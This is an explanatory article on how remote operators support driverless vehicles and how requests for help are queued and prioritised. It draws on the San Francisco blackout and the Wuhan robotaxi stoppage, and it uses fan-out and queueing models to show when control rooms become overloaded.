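# Remote operation of autonomous vehicles: who gets human help first when several need it at once

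## How people support driverless vehicles from a distance

In remote operation, people support driverless cars, shuttles and trucks from outside the vehicle, usually from a control room that may be in another city or on another continent. Every company that runs such vehicles on American roads relies on remote staff, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey. One person serves many vehicles, which works as long as few of them need help at the same time. Sometimes more vehicles need help than there are people free to give it, and a person or software has to decide which vehicle comes first. The consequences of that decision depend on what a remote operator can do for a vehicle and what the vehicle does while it waits.

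### The automated driving system and its stopped state

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a person at the wheel. Engineers describe its job using J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. In the standard, the "dynamic driving task" is what a driver does from moment to moment: noticing objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, steering, accelerating, braking and using the lights. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) that a system at level 3 or above performs this whole task, though at level 3 it may still rely on a person who is ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, it must handle its own failures.

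Driverless taxis work at level 4 automation. They need no standby driver, but they drive only within an operational design domain, the conditions the developer built the system for, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather.

When a level 4 system breaks down, or conditions fall outside the domain it was designed for, it has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this state from the minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that leads to it, such as pulling over. Depending on the situation, the safest state available may be a stop on the shoulder or a stop in a traffic lane, where the vehicle still blocks other traffic. Wolf and colleagues assume that the vehicle always finds a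 suitable place and stops there safely. They acknowledge that without this assumption, a person would need some way to override the software and force an immediate halt.

### Who steers and who brakes

A remote operator is any person outside the vehicle who watches, advises or drives it. Companies use many job titles for this work (Zoox has "TeleGuidance tacticians", Motional has "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents), but the roles can be sorted by who controls the steering and brakes from second to second.

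In remote monitoring, the automated driving system drives the vehicle. A person watches one or more vehicles without waiting for a request, and can raise an alarm or order a stop. Wolf and colleagues use a separate term, "remote intervention", for ordering a stop, though sending a single command without steering is closer to monitoring than to driving. The person watching does not have to be in a control room. After Elon Musk claimed in January 2026 that Tesla's taxis in Austin ran with no safety monitor on board, Futurism relayed a report by Electrek that Tesla appeared to have people following the taxis in a second car.

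In remote assistance the automated driving system also keeps control, while a person answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path. J3016 sets no real-time requirement for this kind of help. However, Bogdoll and colleagues point out that recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, so on a strict reading a person who tells the software that an object in the road is a plastic bag has done part of the driving.

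In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates it in real time. A level 4 vehicle on the SAE scale stays at level 4 when it receives remote assistance, but drops to level 1 or 2 while it needs a remote driver.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, rules out remote driving. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that its staff can offer information or advice but have no way to drive a truck. The letter was one of seven that companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026 in reply to his questions. Tesla allows remote driving, but only as a last resort. In its letter of 26 March, the company wrote that its operators may take direct control if every other means has failed. They can do so only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

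Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained operator can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that it has never used remote driving and that nobody has used this tool outside training. Whether the tool counts as remote driving depends on details such as who picks the steering angle and whether the software can still brake for an obstacle. Both companies built their tools for vehicles that have stopped in a bad place and cannot get themselves out.

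### The path of a single request

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a lane that a road crew has closed with an odd arrangement of cones. Either the software finds no plan it rates as clearly right, or the only way around breaks a rule it normally follows, such as not crossing a solid line. The taxi then sends a question to a remote operator, in a message called an assistance request.

Vehicles differ in what they do when they request help. A Motional vehicle first makes a controlled stop or another safe manoeuvre, and it sends most of its requests while stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's software also sends requests as a second check when it could proceed with confidence, so the car may still be driving at the time.

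A vehicle's request for help includes information about its surroundings. Motional's agents see the exterior camera and sensor views and the software's proposed plan. Zoox's tool also transmits sound and shows the vehicle's planned next move.

The next step, assigning each request to an operator, matters most for the order of help. Waymo keeps its free operators in a "work assignment pool", and its system matches each request with an operator certified for that type of question. Tesla's operators can see a queue of help requests but cannot pick a car from it; internal software makes the connection. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, a human fleet manager oversees all the vehicles, ranks their requests and passes them to remote operators, who each deal with one vehicle at a time.

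The operator looks at the scene and then approves the proposed plan, gives a different path, or supplies a fact, such as whether anyone is still in the car. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the operator's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds".

Last, the car's software checks the operator's answer against current sensor data, then accepts, delays or rejects it. One Waymo video shows a car holding back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The operator then becomes available to help other vehicles.

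All seven companies assured Markey that this last check would stop a vehicle from acting on dangerous advice. His office countered with a case that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, had examined, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote operator. Software can detect a cyclist in the way without help. But when it asks a person what a situation means because it is unsure, as in the bus case, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

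Waymo says the automated driving system resolves "a vast majority" of requests on its own before an operator responds. Many of the requests open at any given moment will therefore disappear without help, and those that stay open longest are likely to come from cars that cannot proceed.

### While the vehicle waits

The companies say their vehicles are designed to stay safe while they wait for help. Aurora requires a truck to stay safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. A Zoox vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection to the control room. If Waymo's cars lose contact, they keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. When no one can solve a Motional vehicle's problem remotely, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition until staff reach it on the street.

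Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. The objection has some force, since Waymo and Tesla would not need the tools they have built for moving stranded cars if vehicles could always do so. A stopped vehicle is unlikely to hit anything, but it can still block a lane, an intersection or a fire engine, and leave its passengers stranded.

According to Wolf and colleagues, a remote operator can end this state by clearing the vehicle to resume its own route, entering an alternative manoeuvre (by remote assistance or remote driving), or switching off the automated driving system, after which someone has to go to the vehicle in person. If an alternative manoeuvre fails, for example because the network is poor, the vehicle stays where it is.

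Having someone at the scene drive the car away can be quick if the right person is already there. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car in about 30 seconds. In contact with the company, the officer then took nearly another minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car to a nearby garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

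### Staffing in 2026

Waymo first published its staffing in February 2026. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drive more than four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. About half the operators work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo's Event Response Team, which works only from the United States, handles cases that involve more than a question about the road. It responds to collisions, talks to police and riders, arranges towing and collects the data that regulators require.

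The figure of 70 counts only the operators on shift at one time, so Waymo must employ many more. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or close to 300 people at 40 hours each. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* reported that the fleet had grown to more than 3,800 vehicles by September 2026, but it still quoted the February figure of 70 and treated it as the whole workforce. Dividing 3,800 by 70 gives about 54 vehicles per operator, but this ratio is of little use because the fleet figure is from September and the staffing figure is from February.

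The other companies disclosed less. Tesla named two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but gave no headcount. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says it has a "relatively small number" of operators in Ann Arbor, most of whom work office hours. Zoox gave no numbers either, but said it tracks its operators' workload in real time and, when they get busy, can call in more operators, move sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service.

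The Chinese company WeRide told investors that it had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier. Its Chinese competitor Pony.ai has 20. The Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026) reported both figures from a newsletter that follows the companies' earnings calls. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has one operator for every three cars. The same newsletter put Waymo at 43 by dividing vehicles by operators. These ratios do not all describe the same job. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, WeRide and Baidu's Apollo Go use actual teleoperation, while Waymo's operators give advice.

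### What delay does

One-way latency is the time data takes to travel in one direction between vehicle and operator. Markey's office collected the companies' figures, some in follow-up correspondence.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | none |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | none |
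| Nuro | 200 ms | none |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | none |
| Zoox | none | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | none | none |

Even a fraction of a second's delay matters in remote driving. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, the driver sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and a command to brake takes another quarter of a second to arrive. At 30 mph the car travels 6.7 metres in that half-second, more than its own length, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 10 mph it travels 2.2 metres, which is a good argument for a speed cap like Tesla's. According to 2019 research cited by Markey's office, a latency of 300 milliseconds can already make remote driving dangerous.

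Network delay matters little when a car has stopped in front of some cones. The car doesn't move while the image travels to the remote operator, and the cones will still be there half a second later. If something does change, the software checks the path again before the car moves. The delay is also short compared with the time the operator spends thinking. If a reply takes ten seconds, 250 milliseconds each way makes up a twentieth of the total.

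This makes the dispute between Waymo and Senator Markey over the Philippine centres much less important. Waymo argues that latency depends less on physical distance than on the route through the network, and points to two American centres more than 1,000 miles apart with the same latency. Markey's office replies that latency is two-thirds higher for the overseas centres than for the domestic ones. Both sides have their numbers right, and the difference between overseas and domestic latency is a tenth of a second.

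Delay can still make advice wrong when the scene changes quickly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey warned in its 3 February 2026 letter to the companies that the video may be out of date by the time an operator acts on it. A school bus just extending its stop sign would be such a case. The office later asked whether latency had contributed to the school bus incident, without evidence that it had. It also found no research or federal standard establishing how much latency is too much for remote assistance.

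### What a staffing ratio leaves out

Waymo has 70 operators for 3,000 cars. Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improvement in the world, took this ratio as proof that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without asking for human input. Futurism also thought the ratio supported Waymo's claims, but added that nobody outside the company knows how often operators step in. The companies have all declined to disclose how often this happens.

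Seventy people who handle one car each can drive at most 70 cars at a time, about 2% of the fleet, so the suspicion that Waymo's taxis are secretly driven by remote control cannot be right. The ratio of operators to cars does not show how often the cars request help, because the number of busy operators depends on the number of requests multiplied by how long each one takes.

Suppose that the 70 operators are busy half of the time, so that 35 are at work at any moment. If a request takes ten seconds, each of them clears 360 an hour and together they clear 12,600. That is about four requests per car per hour, or five for every ride. If a request takes five minutes, the same people clear 420 an hour, which comes to one request per car every seven hours and roughly one for every six rides. The ratio is identical in both cases and the frequency differs by a factor of thirty. (The sum treats every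 car as being on the road and every operator as able to take any request, neither of which is true.)

Regulators can also set the ratio of operators to vehicles, regardless of the software's ability. Chinese authorities long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, partly for safety and partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the rule. WeRide's increase from 10 to 40 cars per operator in a year may therefore reflect better software, a looser rule, or operators working harder. Percentages can also mislead. Motional reported that help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. Its software has evidently become better at getting around obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

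Average request rates also don't show when requests arrive. Seventy people can handle 420 five-minute requests in an hour if the requests arrive evenly, but they can't answer them all promptly if 400 arrive in the same minute.

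## When many vehicles need help at the same moment

Four hundred requests in one minute would be extremely unlikely if each car got into trouble for its own reasons. When one car meets a double-parked van, another is no more likely to meet a badly marked building site. Independent requests like these average out over a large fleet. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs a person for 1% of its time on the road. On average, 30 cars need help at any moment, and the typical deviation from that average (the standard deviation) is between five and six, so 70 operators would almost never all be busy. A fleet of 300 cars has an average of three and a deviation of nearly two, so it needs proportionally more operators in reserve.

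The calculation fails when many vehicles need help at the same time because of one shared cause, such as a power cut, a flood or a network failure. This is called correlated demand. A larger fleet gives no protection, since twice as many cars in the affected area will send roughly twice as many requests. Correlated demand also barely affects long-run averages. If requests ran at twenty times their normal rate for five hours in a year, the yearly average would rise by only about 1%.

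### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dead lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections. Human drivers had to swerve around them. One resident found five of the cars at the traffic light outside his apartment.

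Most of the known detail comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state bodies that regulate driverless taxis. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also spoke for the fire department, the police and the emergency managers. Put side by side, their times give this sequence:

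| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | First dark signals; cars cross them without notable trouble | |
| 2:20 pm | | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to let more crews in |
| About 3 pm | Some cars return to the depot because Waymo's own sites have lost power | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests rise far above normal and answers slow down | |
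| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:43 pm | | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Staff call again to ask when someone will move the car in the ambulance's way |
| 6 to 8 pm | | Reports of robotaxi trouble reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove at some point in the area without power. They had 1,593 stoppage events, which California's reporting rules define as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Over 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to go and retrieve it.

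Some later accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars that stopped. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of a 2 March hearing held by city supervisors that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Local News Matters also wrote of over 1,500 inoperable vehicles. Waymo had little more than half that number in the area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages. That is an average of almost two stops per Waymo vehicle in the area, but the average doesn't show how many different cars stopped, because some may have stopped five times and others not at all.

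Waymo also warns against blaming all 1,593 stops on dark signals, because some came from erratic human drivers, general congestion, or routine events such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. It adds that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed the help it got. These are fair points about the count, though a car stuck in a jam that other robotaxis helped to cause is still part of the problem. The count also doesn't distinguish a car that blocks a street for two minutes from one that blocks it for fifty. The length and place of each stop would settle much of this, but Waymo reports those details to the commission in confidence, and the SFMTA says the city cannot see them.

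The city's records are incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than documenting robotaxis. Even so, the SFMTA found 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one vehicle. In seven, Waymo cars blocked vehicles belonging to Muni, the city's public transport system, and delayed one by 41 minutes. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve manually, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage, but that total includes cars parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two instances in which police officers, firefighters or other emergency staff moved a car themselves, while the SFMTA found at least four.

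The blackout overloaded both Waymo's staff and the city's dispatchers. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were handling 3,978 emergency calls that day instead of the usual 2,785, and calls to the fire department were up by 58%, so each unanswered call to Waymo tied up a dispatcher the city could hardly spare. The city had a similar problem on a smaller scale on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

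### How a cautious rule became a fault

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This rule is sensible for a single car, because the answer usually comes within seconds and a mistake in a busy intersection could kill someone. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the blackout, that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

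During a large outage, the cost of asking depends on what every other car is doing. Suppose 400 robotaxis are driving through a blackout, each one meets a dark signal every five minutes, and an operator needs a full minute for each confirmation because the intersections are crowded. Together the cars reach 80 dark signals a minute. If they ask at one signal in ten, eight operators can keep up. If they ask at every signal, the work takes 80 operators, more than Waymo said in February that it had on duty in the whole world. Nothing about any single car has changed between the two cases except how readily it asks. (The numbers are invented. Waymo has not published how many requests its operators received that evening.)

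Waymo is probably right that its cars handled most intersections well. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which is more than four crossings for every long stop, even if all 1,593 long stops happened at such signals. But traffic can jam even when most crossings succeed, because a car that fails to move holds up everyone behind it.

Some of the cars behind the stopped robotaxi were other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith called this the striking feature of the pictures from that night. He suggested that clearing such a jam could require operators to free particular cars before others, or several together, and that this is hard for a company whose system treats each vehicle as independent. Imagine three robotaxis in a line at a dark intersection, where the last car sent its request first. An operator who takes requests in order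 of arrival clears the last car, but it cannot move because the other two are in front of it. By the time they have gone, the scene has changed and the last car may have to send another request, which lengthens the queue after the operator has already wasted a minute on the first.

Smith wrote before Waymo had explained the delays, and he labelled his diagnosis as speculation. He suggested that the network might have failed, that the cars might have rejected operators' advice, or that Waymo might have had a problem he had seen across the industry, which is inadequate systems for assessing, sorting, queuing and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. He argued that poor sorting could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo later confirmed the shortage when it described a "backlog", but it did not say in what order operators handled the requests.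 The company has since begun to create a system for setting priorities, which gives some support to Smith's guess about sorting.

He also objected to what the cars did while they waited. For four years he had argued that the definition of the minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. He thought a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, might be better classified as level 3. What the car does matters more here than its level, because a car that clears the intersection before stopping can wait at the back of the queue for help for half an hour without blocking an ambulance.

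The mobile network may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) cited experts who suspected that the blackout had interrupted the mobile service remote operators depend on. A Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this in The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025), blaming the delays on the scale of the outage and its effect on "local connectivity". In the January filing, the company attributed the slow answers only to the volume of requests. The volume was probably the main cause, since the trouble began when requests surged, five hours after the first signals failed. But some cars may have been waiting for a connection rather than a free operator.

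### When to take the cars off the road

In Fortune's report, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. He thought the company should have suspended its service as soon as its vehicles began to have trouble.

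Waymo's delay was longer by the city's account than by its own. Waymo says about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. According to the city, firefighters had moved a Waymo car out of their way three and a half hours before the suspension, and dispatchers had been calling the hotline for almost three hours. It is also unclear what prompted the decision. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's leadership on Saturday to ask for the cars' immediate removal, and The San Francisco Standard raised the possibility that the company acted on his request.

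One argument against stopping at the first dark signal is that most cars coped for several hours, and people needed rides. Fortune reported on a man who had to get to the airport after his train station closed. But after a suspension, cars must still finish their trips and find a place to park or drive back to a depot, through the same dark intersections. In San Francisco, reports of stuck vehicles peaked in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service. A company that waits until its operators are overwhelmed therefore has to withdraw its fleet when it can help the fewest cars. This is a strong reason to act on a rising request rate, before the queue forms.

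### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals, so they need to request help less often. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, told the supervisors that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Another Waymo manager took responsibility at the same hearing for the communication gaps that evening, Wang reported.

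Marking a region is the more important of these changes because it reduces the number of requests competing for an operator. Hundreds of cars had in effect been sending the same request, to confirm that a dark signal was really out of order, and one person can confirm that for the whole area. The car or an operator still has to judge at the time whether a particular intersection is clear. As Waymo describes them, though, both the alert and the marking deal with traffic signals that lose power, and an earthquake would also bring down buildings, close roads and damage mobile networks.

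Critics thought the company should have foreseen this. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the federal road safety agency, told journalists that a blackout was "not an edge case" in a state that loses power all the time. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. The SFMTA asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, drafted in consultation with the city and tested in joint exercises. It reasoned that the risk to the whole system rises with the number of vehicles, as one would expect if vehicles tend to need help at the same time.

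Waymo also told the supervisors that it was creating what SFCTA called a "triage-type" system for prioritising operational issues. Triage means using a preset rule to rank those who need help by how urgent their need is and how much help can achieve. It is unclear whether the new system covers the questions that cars send to remote operators or only larger problems, such as a fire department waiting for a tow. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would add staff to shorten its response times. They also declined to give the ratio of operators to vehicles, although Waymo had published the worldwide numbers of both in February.

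### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The next large stoppage hit Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, in the city of Wuhan. The police released few details. According to their 1 April statement, as summarised by Zhang for the Chinese news service ECNS, the emergency hotline received reports from around 8:57 pm that several Apollo Go vehicles had stopped on the roads. The police said that all passengers got out uninjured and that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure, though the exact cause was still under investigation.

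The police did not say in their statement how many cars were involved. The usual figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard of Hong Kong. The share of the fleet affected is also uncertain. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, put the number of driverless Apollo Go cars in Wuhan at more than 1,000, while other reports put it in the hundreds.

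Many of the cars stopped in dangerous places. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) described some in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads, with hazard lights flashing. The stoppage seems to have led to at least three crashes, according to Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, which drew on reporting by Wired. In one, a driver hit a stationary robotaxi after the car ahead of him swerved to avoid it.

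Passengers could open the doors, but some did not dare to step out into fast traffic, and their success in reaching the company varied widely. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, Jiemian News, 2026) describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after half an hour the car played an automated message citing a "network issue". A livestreamer on an expressway needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to get through, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). Another passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), pressed the emergency button and reached an agent in about ten seconds. A message on the screen had stated that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody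 had come after ten. The agent cited a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger walked away.

Much of the Chinese press now treats a lost connection as the established cause. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the news site ifeng, stated without giving a source that the cars had lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, and that each had then followed its minimal-risk strategy and stopped where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, had considered a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. His inference is plausible and fits what the company told passengers, but a faulty update or a failed server could also stop many cars together, and a customer service agent may call any of these a network fault. In April an official of Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings.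 FintecDaily wrote that by early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired.

Apollo Go's service in Wuhan has only partly resumed. It stopped taking orders throughout the city on 1 April, and the authorities suspended new robotaxi licences across China. They resumed issuing licences after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Residents saw Apollo Go cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August customers could order rides in three districts, Jingkai, Caidian and Hanyang, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). These areas are mostly outside the crowded centre, and some customers in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car.

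### Too few people or no connection

The two incidents pose different problems for deciding who gets help first, though they looked alike from the street. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) counts them as two mass failures in under four months and attributes both to robotaxis' dependence on central cloud systems.

In San Francisco, operators were working and most cars could probably reach them, but there were more requests than operators. The order in which they answered therefore mattered. A minute spent helping the car in front of the ambulance would have done more good than a minute spent helping one on a quiet side street. More operators or fewer requests would also have helped.

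If the press is right about Wuhan, none of these remedies would have worked there, because no answer would have reached a vehicle even if Baidu had had one operator for every car and an excellent rule for ranking requests. Safety would have depended on what each car did without a connection, above all on whether it left the traffic lane before it stopped. China has since drafted a standard on this point. San Francisco and Wuhan may differ less than this suggests. Poor connectivity delayed some answers in San Francisco, and in Wuhan the passenger on the Third Ring Road said that his car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency call system had responded. Either some link to that car was working by then, or the car had recovered by itself.

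Even when every connection is down, someone has to decide which cars responders should reach first by road. Police officers and Baidu's staff had about 100 cars to reach that night, and a passenger in the fast lane of an elevated road was in more danger than one at the kerb.

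## How many vehicles one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one remote operator can serve before vehicles start to wait for attention. It depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long each request takes. The idea comes from research on people who control several robots at once, which began long before driverless taxis had control rooms.

### The fan-out formula

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can, on average, go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back to its best. While one robot runs unattended the person can help others, as many as there are interaction times in one neglect time. Adding the original robot gives the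 formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot runs alone for three minutes and then needs one minute of help, the person can help three others during those three minutes, and so manages four. For a driverless taxi, neglect time is the run time between one answer and the next request, and interaction time is the handling time, which is how long a request keeps an operator busy. Doubling the run time raises fan-out as much as halving the handling time.

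Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), had used a simpler version without the "plus one", and they measured fan-out by counting the robots in motion. They therefore don't count a taxi stopped at some cones while an operator studies the picture, whereas Crandall and colleagues do.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with groups of eight people who raced to search a maze with 18 simulated robots. Participants kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the planning robots reached 9.1. A machine's fan-out therefore depends on its surroundings, and a robotaxi's can drop sharply within minutes if the traffic lights fail.

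The formula gives an upper limit that operators usually do not reach in practice. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into checking all the robots and picking one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Checking and recalling take longer when there are more robots, so interaction time increases with the number of robots, which it is used to predict. People also interrupted robots that could have continued alone, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the machine. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, likewise finds the older models too optimistic, because their definition of neglect time does not separate the robot's ability from the person's behaviour. Robotaxi operators at Waymo and Tesla spend no time choosing among requests, because software assigns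 them, but they still have to make sense of each new scene.

Two conditions in Crandall and colleagues' paper matter more for robotaxis. The robots must be independent, meaning that one robot's performance does not depend on another's, which is not true of three taxis stuck in a line at a dark intersection. The result also depends on the threshold. With the same cars and staff, a company that accepts cars standing in traffic for two minutes will get a higher fan-out than one that accepts ten seconds.

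### The fleet as a closed queue

Multiplying fan-out by the number of operators gives the largest fleet that a control room can serve promptly. Predicting what happens to a larger fleet requires a model of the queue. A taxi that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so demand falls as the line grows, and the line settles at some length instead of growing forever. Mathematicians call this a closed queue. The simplest kind of queue model doesn't fit a taxi fleet because it assumes that customers keep arriving at the same rate however long the line is.

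Take an invented case with 829 vehicles, three minutes of driving between requests, 30 seconds to answer one, and 70 operators. (The 829 are Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout and the 70 are its operators worldwide, so the two numbers don't belong together. The two times are made up.)

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can serve, is 180 seconds divided by 30 seconds, plus one, which makes seven. Seventy operators can therefore serve 490 vehicles, with 420 driving and 70 getting help at any moment. The fleet has 829 vehicles, 339 more than the operators can serve.

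With 829 vehicles, the operators are never idle. Each answers two requests a minute, and together they answer 140, so each car gets an answer every 5.9 minutes on average (829 divided by 140). The car drives for three of those minutes and stands still for the other 2.9, which is the mean time from request to answer. This includes about 2.4 minutes waiting for an operator and half a minute with one.

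With only 35 operators, the team can give 70 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 11.8 minutes. The car drives for three of those minutes and is delayed for the other 8.8, which is three times the delay with twice as many operators.

The general rule for an overloaded control room is:

time from request to answer = vehicles × handling time ÷ operators − run time

The table applies the model to fleets of different sizes, each with 70 operators. In the model, run times and handling times vary randomly around their averages, so short queues already form at 490 vehicles.

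| Vehicles | Mean time from request to answer | Vehicles driving at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 min | 343 |
| 490 | 0.6 min | 410 |
| 600 | 1.3 min | 420 |
| 700 | 2.0 min | 420 |
| 829 | 2.9 min | 420 |

With up to about 490 vehicles, the operators have idle time to deal with an extra car. Beyond that they have none, so each additional car makes every other car wait 0.43 seconds longer, and a hundred additional cars add 43 seconds. The last column shows a worse problem for the company. The number of cars driving stops rising at 420, because the operators cannot release cars any faster. Going from 600 vehicles to 829 therefore only increases the number of cars standing still, by 229.

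A fall in run time can overload a fleet's operators even if no cars are added. If the 829 cars drive for half an hour between requests, fan-out is 61 and only about 14 of the 70 operators are busy on average. If the run time drops to six minutes, about 64 are busy, but cars still get answers with almost no wait. The operators reach their limit at a run time of 5.4 minutes. Below that, each minute taken off the run time adds a minute to the delay, which is 0.9 minutes at a run time of five minutes, 1.9 at four and 2.9 at three.

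Waiting times change very little while requests become five times as frequent, and then a queue forms quite suddenly. The number of busy operators rises much earlier, so a manager who watched only waiting times would miss the early increase in load.

The real queue could be shorter or longer than this. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an operator responds, which removes those requests from the queue. But stopped cars hold up the cars behind them, and an intersection full of stranded taxis takes longer to judge than an empty one. This would shorten run times and lengthen handling times when operators are already fully occupied. The mean also doesn't show how evenly the delay is spread across cars, which depends on the order in which operators answer.

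### Several requests on one screen

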